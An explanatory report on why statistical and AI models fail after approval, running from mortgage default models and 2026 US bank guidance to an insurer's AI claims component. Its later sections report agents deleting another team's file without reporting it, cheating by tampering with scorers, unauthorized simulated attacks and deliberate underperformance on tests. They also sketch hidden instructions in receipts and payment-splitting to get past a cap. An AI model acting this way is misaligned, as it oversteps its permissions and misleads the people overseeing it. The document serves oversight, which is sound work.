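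Mortgage lenders were slower to adopt credit scores than credit card companies. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, encouraged lenders to use the scores, and automated approval software spread soon afterwards. The OCC issued its guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997.

Congress later asked the Federal Reserve to study the effects of scoring. Its report, published in August 2007, used the credit records of about 300,000 people, matched with demographic data. It found that scores predicted risk in the population as a whole and within every major demographic group, and that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than white and Asian people. Black borrowers also fell behind more often than their scores predicted, while Asian borrowers and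 recent immigrants fell behind less often than predicted. The characteristics in the scores did not stand in for race, though a few partly stood in for age.

By then few people regarded credit scoring as an experiment, and the report's findings supported that view. But its repayment data ended in 2004, when house prices were still rising. By the time the report came out, the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) was already collapsing.

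### How a good model went wrong

Statistical models of mortgage default use credit scores alongside other data, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted such a model to subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000 and compared its predictions with the outcomes of loans made from 2001 onwards. The model predicted too few defaults among the later loans, and its errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little documentation of their income.

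Rajan and colleagues explain this by distinguishing hard information, which a third party can verify, from soft information, which it can't. A credit score and a tax return are hard information. A loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job is soft information, and so is the discovery that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of a house. The model failed through a series of reasonable decisions:

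1. A lender that keeps its loans loses money when borrowers default. If the recorded data leave it unsure about an applicant, it pays someone to find out more, and it rejects some people whose data look acceptable.
2. Analysts fit a model to the loans that remain. The model contains only recorded data, but its low default rates partly reflect the loan officers' extra work.
3. Lenders start selling more loans to investors, who pool them and collect the repayments. Investors set their price from the recorded data because they can't check what a loan officer learned.
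4. Finding out more now costs the lender money without raising the price of the loan, so the lender stops doing it.
5. Applicants whom a loan officer would once have rejected get loans. They have the same recorded data as the people who would have passed, so the same score now describes a riskier group.

A hypothetical group of 100 applicants with identical scores shows how large the effect could be. Eighty are reliable and have a 5 percent chance of defaulting, and 20 are in trouble and have a 50 percent chance. If loan officers identify and reject those 20, the default rate is 5 percent, and a model fitted to these loans will predict 5 percent for anyone with that score. If the officers stop screening applicants, all 100 get loans and about 14 default. The model still predicts 5 defaults, about a third of the actual number, even though nobody has changed it and every score is correct.

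Interest rates provide some evidence that lenders stopped considering information beyond credit scores and loan size relative to house value. In 1997, those two measures explained only 3 percent of the variation in rates on new loans, so lenders were evidently considering other things. By 2006, the two measures explained almost 50 percent.

Falling house prices do not seem to fully explain the model's error. Rajan and colleagues found that the model had already predicted too few defaults for loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. They also tested a model that they kept refitting to newer loans and supplied with the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan. About half of the error remained. Finally, they fitted a model to early loans with little documentation and used it to predict defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000, before selling loans became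 so common. Its average error was close to zero, so the method seems to have worked while lenders' behaviour stayed the same.

Lost soft information may not account for all of the remaining half. Some borrowers lied about their incomes, and loan terms became riskier. But lost soft information explains why the errors were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their jobs, income and assets, which a general economic decline would not explain as easily.

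Rajan and colleagues treat the failure as an example of the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a relationship measured under one set of rules may not hold under another, because people respond to the change. Investors trusted recorded data enough to buy loans based on it, so lenders no longer had a reason to collect anything else. Rating agencies relied on similar models. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent, but only in November 2007, after the market had collapsed.

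### Failures without that cause

Default models can also fail for reasons other than the sale of loans. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) working paper, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. They counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or had a worse outcome, such as foreclosure. They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in each of the other years.

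In some versions they also gave the model the changes in unemployment, mortgage rates and house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known. The table shows some of the results for logistic regression.

| Loans used to fit the model | Loans it predicted | Error for house purchases | Error for refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 37% too few defaults | Over 52% too few |
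| 2007 | 2006 | 47% too many | 113% too many |
| 2006, with the economic future known | 2007 | 12% too few | 32% too few |
| 2009, with the economic future known | 2015 | 42% too many | 52% too many |

Even a one-year gap produced large errors when the economy was changing quickly. Predictions were much better when conditions stayed similar. The model fitted to purchase loans from 2012 was never more than about 20 percent off over the next four years. But even perfect economic forecasts did not make the models reliable, because how much each characteristic mattered also changed. Among loans made in 2007, buyers who put no money down were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60 percent of the house's value. For loans made in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points.

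Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It can find complicated patterns that logistic regression misses, but it usually predicted worse than logistic regression for years outside its training data. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. Other machine-learning methods might do better, since Kiefer and Mayock tested only one, on data with few variables. But a more flexible model still can't learn from old loans how borrowers will behave in conditions that the loan data doesn't cover.

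These failures continued after private companies had almost stopped packaging mortgages for investors. The share of new mortgages packaged this way fell from about 42 percent in 2006 to 2 percent in 2019. Rajan and colleagues may therefore be right about the early 2000s without having found a general cause. Kiefer and Mayock measured whether models predicted the right number of defaults, and note that a model can do this badly and still rank borrowers well.

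The predictions were also too low in some cases and too high in others. The model fitted to purchase loans from 2007 predicted more than four and a half times as many defaults in 2015 as occurred. A lender relying on this model would have turned away or overcharged many people who were going to repay.

### What American bank regulators changed in 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on all kinds of models, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance asked banks to have independent experts challenge each model, to compare its predictions with outcomes, and to review it at least once a year. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance, and the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

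The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps many of the old recommendations, including comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring whether changes in products, customers or markets have made a model less accurate. But it sets no interval for reviews and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because the agencies' rules have stated since 2021 that guidance lacks the force of law.

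The agencies cite fifteen years of experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. They argue that similar models can pose different risks at different banks, so each bank should fit its checks to its own risks. This is a reasonable argument against reviewing a trivial model every year. Ending the 1997 guidance also looks like ordinary normalization, because credit scoring is no longer new and the general guidance still covers it.

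The lack of any minimum for important models is the weaker part of the case. Performance drift does not become less likely as a technology becomes familiar, and the mortgage models failed after lenders had been using scores for decades. The definition of the risk has also narrowed, from "adverse consequences" of wrong or misused models in 2011 to adverse *financial* consequences in the new guidance. A bank could read this as excluding harm to applicants it wrongly refuses, because their losses do not appear in its accounts.

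The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models. Novelty is normally a reason for extra scrutiny, though there is a case for waiting, because rules written for models that estimate a number may not suit an agent that moves money. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that banks have to sort out many of the problems themselves. A bank could have more official advice on a decades-old scoring formula than on an agent that approves loans.

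In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they appear not to have done so by early December. Examiners had nevertheless begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk levels for examiners to use.

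Some politicians want more oversight. State attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee demanded that regulators scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks.

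On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems, and it covers credit decisions. It recommends judging a system by the harm its failure could cause rather than by its sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

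Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's guidance on monitoring, which says that banks may track both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and may reassess a system after a material change. This is good advice, but it creates no requirements or even expectations for banks. Generative and agentic AI previously had no specific guidance, and now there is a list of things examiners may ask about.

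### Whether lenders must look at effects on different groups

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B had allowed claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it harmed one group much more than others and the lender lacked a legitimate justification. A scorecard that never used race could therefore be unlawful because of its effects. Under the new rule, the Act does not allow such claims. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a stand-in for race.

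The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits but, in the bureau's reading, does not mention effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws that do refer to effects, but has never decided whether this Act allows them. The bureau also worries that lenders afraid of such claims may consider race or sex to protect themselves, which the Act was meant to prevent, or may avoid new and cheaper methods.

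Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report that described courts as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Many added that claims based on effects matter more as AI makes decisions harder to understand, since it may be impossible to show what a complicated model was "intended" to do. The Senate report is strong evidence of what some legislators wanted, but courts now give much more weight to the text of a law than to its history, so they could uphold the bureau's reading.

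The rule was due to take effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a federal court to overturn it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), two of the four plaintiffs sell lenders software and analysis for checking whether their lending is fair, so they have a commercial interest in the old rule. Mortgages may be less affected than car loans or credit cards, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

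A scorecard could predict defaults equally well for two groups and still have a disparate impact by rejecting one of them far more often. But the threat of disparate impact claims gave lenders a reason to examine results by group, which can also reveal inaccurate predictions. A lender sees the defaults of people it accepted but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can lose good customers from one group for years without any sign in its records. For this reason, one industry commenter was only partly right to tell the CFPB that lenders have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers without being threatened.

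### How to keep comparing

A lender can avoid some of these problems by recording each prediction when it makes the decision, then comparing it with the outcome. It should group loans made in the same period into *cohorts* and compare the cohorts at the same age. Otherwise, many new loans that have not had time to go bad will make the portfolio look healthier than it is. If outcomes are measured over two years, a lender in January 2007 has complete results only for loans it made by January 2005, so it also needs earlier signs, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. To learn about the people it refuses, it can make loans of limited size to a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff.

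Each approval by the claims component is in effect a prediction that the payment is correct. An audit, a fraud investigation or a dispute with a repair shop may later show whether it was. The insurer's random samples show whether staff agree with the component at the time, but both may accept the same false receipt. The insurer should therefore also follow some paid claims for several months and contact the repair shops directly.

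The insurer should also keep separating its results by kind of claim, because a change in the mix can hide a rising error rate in one of them. Suppose the component handles 6,000 windscreen claims a month with 0.5 serious mistakes per 1,000, and 4,000 household goods claims with 1 per 1,000. That makes seven mistakes a month. Later the mix shifts to 9,000 windscreen claims and 1,000 household goods claims, and the error rate for household goods rises to 2.5 per 1,000. The total is still seven. If the insurer found every mistake, it would find about 15 in six months of household goods claims, where it expected six. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 700 times.

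Comparing results by customer group is harder when the insurer doesn't know which group each customer belongs to. Lenders often estimate race from names and addresses, and some commenters asked the CFPB whether lenders could legally keep using these estimates to check their own compliance. An insurer can at least compare groups it already records, such as customers with different types of policy.

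The mortgage failure also gives the insurer a reason to examine more than the component itself and find out who has changed their behaviour because they trust it.

| Who might change | What they might do | What the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who take customers' calls | Stop reporting suspicious claims because they expect the component to catch them | The number of reports each month |
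| Repair shops | Raise prices to just under the $2,000 cap | The share of bills between $1,900 and $2,000 |
| Dishonest customers | Copy receipts that have already worked | Receipts that are nearly identical |
| The fraud team | Spend less time on alerts about claims the component approved | How many alerts staff investigate, and how quickly |
| Managers | Send it more difficult claims | The mix of claims compared with the mix at approval |

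The first row describes almost exactly the same failure as the mortgage case. Suppose call staff used to report 20 suspicious claims a month, which went to a person instead of the component, and the component made ten serious mistakes a month on the rest. If staff stop reporting, those 20 claims go to the component too. If half are false and it approves them all, it makes 20 serious mistakes a month, even though the forms look the same as before and it is no worse at reading them.

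When predictions and outcomes diverge, the insurer should find out why before it retrains the component. The new US guidance mentions adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model, and any of these could correct its average prediction. In the mortgage example, a refitted model would predict a 14 percent default rate for all 100 applicants. That would protect the lender, but the 80 reliable applicants would pay higher interest or lose their loans because nobody was distinguishing them from the other 20. Similarly, retraining the claims component might subject every customer to more suspicion, when the better remedy would be to get the call staff reporting again.

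## Noticing when an AI component gains abilities after approval

Comparing predictions with outcomes will reveal when a claims component gets worse at its job, but not when it gains other abilities while doing that job as well as before or better. This capability drift, unlike performance drift, may not change any number the insurer collects, because the insurer counts mistakes on claims and the new ability may be unrelated to claims. A component could even misread more receipts after an update while becoming much better at navigating a computer network.

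### Where new abilities come from

A supplier can replace a model without changing its name. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, succeeding in three tries out of ten. A later version of the same model succeeded in six out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the later version also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

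Further training can change a model in ways that are just as easy to miss. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT. The model kept the name GPT-4o after each update.

New tools and permissions add abilities without any change to the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. An agent with permission only to list files would have had to ask someone to delete them.

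A longer memory lets a component connect things it used to handle separately. If the claims component forgets each claim after deciding it, a fraudster's hidden instruction can affect only one payment. With memory, the component could carry the instruction into later claims, or work out which kinds of claim staff tend to check. Memory can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found this in some cases with ChatGPT, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

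Better instructions can improve the results of a model that has not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how two sentences limiting the length of answers lowered two models' results on one evaluation by 3 percent. Removing such instructions would raise results by about as much. More computing time can also improve results, which is why AISI plots each model's progress through an attack against the amount of text it has processed.

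People also find new uses for a component. OpenAI saw many more users asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in 2025 than a year earlier, and it had not made that use a main focus of its safety work. At the insurer, an employee might paste in a doctor's letter and ask whether an injury sounds genuine, although the approval covers only windscreens and household goods.

### When every report improves

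Suppose the supplier upgrades the model after the claims component has reached the last stage of the insurer's plan, in which staff check 200 claims a month. Serious mistakes fall from ten a month to five. Customers complain less, the fraud team gets fewer alerts, and managers start discussing raising the $2,000 cap.

The upgrade also makes the insurer less likely to look closely at the component, because several of the conditions for bringing back closer checks depend on mistakes, and the upgraded component makes fewer. The chance that a month's sample contains a mistake and triggers more checks falls from 18 percent to just under 10 percent. The plan restores full checks for a new model version, but that helps only if someone at the insurer knows the version has changed.

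The new model can do things that nobody considered at approval. Suppose testers had hidden instructions in receipts and found that the old model lost track of any with more than two steps, while the new one can follow ten. The old model ignored a password that an employee had once typed into a note in an old claim file, but the new one recognizes that it is useful. The new model can also get around the payment cap by settling a $3,500 repair with two payments of $1,750. The cap still works as written, and a checker who sees only one payment may find nothing wrong.

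The old component was therefore safe partly because of what it could not do. The insurer never listed this limit as a safeguard because nobody had designed it, just as nobody had listed the elevator operators' habit of turning passengers away.

Fewer mistakes can be a sign of new abilities, because a modest improvement on short tasks can make a big difference on a long one. Suppose a harmful action takes 32 steps, like AISI's simulated attack, and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and the model cannot retry, it will complete all 32 about 3 percent of the time (0.9³²). If it halves its errors and gets 95 percent of steps right, it will succeed 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it will succeed 72 percent of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these numbers are only illustrative.

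Tests that cover only the approved task will not show that a component has gained other abilities, because a model that could break into the payment system would score the same on old windscreen claims as one that couldn't.

The change can also go unnoticed if an inventory lists the product's name instead of the model version. An entry like "claims assistant, approved in March" stays accurate through every upgrade. Even a careful customer may struggle to find out what changed. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that results had become less consistent although the settings had stayed the same since April. The customer asks whether Google can replace the model without changing its name, and whether any model name is permanent. The results may have varied for another reason, but the customer evidently couldn't tell.

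The people who would have asked about new abilities may also have moved to other work. After an approval, a company has little reason to keep its security specialists and lawyers working together on one component. The supplier's notice of a new version might then go to a purchasing department that notices only the lower price.

Laws and company policies can miss a model if they set their thresholds relative to the newest models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI checked for abilities such as making biological weapons only in models that might be at the frontier. This reserves expensive tests for the models most likely to need them, but other models catch up. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. It later measured a smaller gap in cyber abilities, but cautioned that downloadable models might not match the latest jumps as quickly. A model can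 therefore fall below today's threshold with abilities that would have put it above the threshold a year ago.

### How much can change between models

Results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, show roughly how large these changes can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 11 successes in 11 runs support a success rate above about 76 percent.

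Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm and, unlike in its earlier networks, did not plant a weak path for the models to find. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no login. AISI told them only to recover a scrambled form of the password belonging to the research network's main administrator. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

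Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

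The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, but AISI thinks the models might do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding them. The results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended insurer, but GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same conditions and failed anyway. Part of the difference may come from comparing separate product lines, since OpenAI also sells a GPT-6.2 Sol.

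Other tests showed more gradual improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, includes one set of challenges on which success rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, and from 17 to 39 percent at the hard level. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. A model either takes over Zero Energy or it doesn't, so steady progress on the individual steps could look like a sudden leap.

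An approval can go out of date quickly. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long human experts would need to do the tasks it can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded this trend.

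An ability does harm only if the component uses it, and models differ greatly in how readily they take improper shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and agents attempt each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent.

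Those two models belong to different generations and product lines, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a single upgrade. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6 percent of runs. An insurer whose inventory listed only "Gemini 4" would not know which rate was relevant. The scenarios also differ from claims work, so neither figure predicts how often a claims component would cheat.

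A newer model does not necessarily behave better. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. GPT-6.2 Astra later cheated in 0.8 percent of Gray Swan's runs. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a different version and a different test, so an insurer could not conclude from it that the earlier problem had gone away.

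### Changes that suppliers missed

Suppliers know far more about their models than their customers do, but even they have released changes without noticing important effects. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

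OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor test because OpenAI had partly trained the update to win users' approval.

User feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle. It now promises to explain even small updates and to test for sycophancy before release.

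Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers during August and September 2025 to three faults in the software and settings used to run it, rather than to a new model. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

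The third fault appeared because Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround. They thought they had fixed the problem it addressed, but didn't know it was also hiding a deeper bug that could make the model miss the most likely next word.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had complained since early August, but their reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August there were enough reports for Anthropic to investigate. It corrected most of the faults in the first half of September. These faults caused performance drift, but they show that behaviour can change while the model stays the same.

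Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the agent's default level of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added instructions limiting the length of answers. Companies that used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing missed the bug, and weeks of internal tests found nothing wrong with the length limits. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems.

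While investigating, Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is very little evidence, but an insurer that switched its component from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 might have made it better at finding software flaws without seeing any sign of the change in its claims data.

Users exposed these problems because answers had become worse or stranger. They have much less reason to complain when a model gains an ability they never asked for, so complaints are a poor way to detect capability drift.

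### Remedies and what they miss

The insurer can start by using a fixed version, which the supplier agrees not to change. It needs one to follow its own plan, which requires five months of checking 20 percent of claims before the last stage. GPT-4o changed about once every ten weeks in its first year, and at that pace the insurer would never complete the five months on the same version.

But keeping the same model version doesn't keep everything around it the same. Willison recorded that a faulty upgrade to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the model's quality for 56.5 hours in August 2025, although the model version hadn't changed. New instructions, tools and uses can also let an unchanged model do more. The insurer also misses out on improvements while it waits. If an upgrade would cut the component's mistakes from ten a month to five, each month of delay means five avoidable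 wrong payments, or up to $10,000 under the cap.

Advance notice gives the insurer time to test a change. Its contract should require notice of changes to default settings, hidden instructions and the software that runs the model, as well as to the model itself. But a supplier can only warn about effects it expects, and OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle. The insurer also needs to assign someone to read the notices and decide how to respond.

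The insurer can find out for itself with a private set of tests. It already has staff decisions on 10,000 claims from the first stage of its plan. It can rerun those claims whenever something changes, and staff need only examine the ones where the new answer differs. Examining 100 such claims at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. The insurer should keep the test claims out of the supplier's training data, as Gray Swan does with its test questions, because a model trained on the answers will look better than it is.

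Regular tests can also detect unannounced changes, but a small set of tests may miss a rare fault. If the insurer tested 500 claims every night, a fault like Anthropic's, which affected 0.8 percent of requests, would affect about four of them, and the component might still get all four right. Tests on old claims also cover only old kinds of fraud and only the approved task.

The insurer therefore needs separate tests for abilities outside that task. Testers could hide a ten-step instruction in a receipt, leave a password in a claim file, or submit a $3,500 repair, all in a copy of the insurer's system with invented customers and no real money. They should record the component's failed attempts as well as its successes, since an attempt that fails now may succeed after the next upgrade.

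A model's failure in such a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability unless the testers tried hard to help it succeed, giving it good instructions and plenty of computing time, as an attacker would. Even then, nobody can list every ability in advance, and a model that recognizes the test may underperform on purpose. General tests are also expensive to create, so the insurer will have to rely on organizations such as AISI to test for broad abilities such as hacking. Because those tests cover only the model itself, the insurer still has to test how it behaves with the tools and permissions the insurer gives it.

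Sometimes the better remedy is a safeguard that works regardless of the component's abilities. The insurer could apply the $2,000 cap to the total paid on a claim instead of to each payment, and remove passwords from the claim files. Then it would matter less whether the next model can find those weaknesses.

Permission logs show what the component can reach. The insurer should regularly compare the component's actual permissions with the ones it approved, and review any requests the system refused. If the component starts trying to open folders it never opened before, someone should find out why. But a log can't show an ability the component hasn't used, and it can miss indirect permissions. For example, if another program carries out the component's notes as instructions, the component can in effect do anything that program can do.

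### Approving some changes in advance

A full review of every change would be slow, and medical device regulators have found a partial alternative. The FDA would normally need to review each significant modification to an AI device. When the FDA's final guidance on the alternative came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt over time. Locking an algorithm keeps the evidence of its safety relevant, but also keeps its known weaknesses in use.

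The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan*, which it first proposed in 2019. It issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*) and again in August 2025 (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

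For example, a company whose software finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. In the plan, the company could name the test images, set a minimum accuracy for each scanner, and explain how missed fractures might harm patients. If the company later wanted the software to look for tumours, it would need a new review.

The insurer could use a similar plan for new receipt layouts. It would specify that only the instructions for reading receipts may change, that the new version must make no more serious mistakes than the approved one on the private test set, and that a wrong reading could lead to a payment of up to $2,000. Staff could then update the instructions as soon as a shop redesigned its receipts.

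This works because the insurer knows what the change is for and can predict most of its effects. That isn't true of "the supplier's next model", because nobody can set test conditions for an ability they don't expect. A plan for changes to the model itself should therefore apply only while tests outside the approved task find no new abilities. If the retrained component can now follow a ten-step hidden instruction, for example, the advance approval no longer covers it.

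### Security fixes that cannot wait

These reviews can delay security fixes. If a supplier discovers that attackers can steal customers' data through the component, a month of testing the fix gives the attackers another month to do it. More capable AI makes such delays more dangerous, because attackers can use the same models. After AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. Too many reviews can also make reviewers less careful, as happened when people had to approve every action of a programming agent.

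The insurer can answer the objection by matching the review to the change and setting out the rules before an emergency.

| Change | Before the component uses it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves the model, instructions, tools and permissions alone | Install it immediately | Run the private tests the same day, and pause automatic payments if the results get worse |
| A change covered by a plan approved in advance | Pass the tests in the plan, including those for new abilities | Check 20 percent of claims for a month |
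| A new model version, further training, longer memory, a new tool, a wider permission or a new kind of claim | Full review of old and new abilities, and of every safeguard that might depend on the component's limits | Check every claim, then reduce the checks in the usual stages |
| An urgent security fix available only in a new model version | Install it immediately, but let the component only recommend payments | Do the full review, then check every claim and reduce the checks in stages |

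The last row is the hardest case. The insurer can install the fix on the first day without yet trusting the new model, because a person will approve every payment until the review is over. This brings back all the work of checking, and customers may wait longer. It is still better than running a component with a known security hole, or giving an unexamined model the old one's permissions.

Even the lightest tier includes a test, because changes that seem unrelated to the model can still affect it. Anthropic's engineers made their routing fault much worse when they were only balancing the load between servers. The insurer can copy one of Anthropic's later remedies by introducing less urgent changes gradually, for instance by sending 5 percent of claims to the new version for two weeks.

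Some companies will be tempted to label an ordinary upgrade as a security fix, so the person who classifies changes should not be someone who benefits from a quick release. That person should also record the reason for each classification so that someone else can check it later.

These tiers apply only when someone makes a change that the insurer knows about. Nobody will notify the insurer when a fraudster finds a better way to prompt the component, or when staff start using it for injury claims. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests for new abilities on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and sooner if an outside organization finds that the same model can do something the insurer assumed it couldn't when approving it.

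## Who decides, and who must prove a fault afterwards

Whoever approves a reduction in checks will sometimes be wrong, and the reduction can remove the means of discovering the mistake. Once staff check only a sample of claims, the insurer has only the component's answer for the rest. A customer who thinks a payment is too low then has to prove it, probably without seeing how the component produced its answer. If the customer can't, any mistake goes unrecorded, and the insurer's decision to reduce the checks looks better than it was.

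English criminal courts ran into this problem after they stopped requiring proof that computers worked.

### Section 69 and its repeal

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put computers under special scrutiny. Anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the section's main wording.

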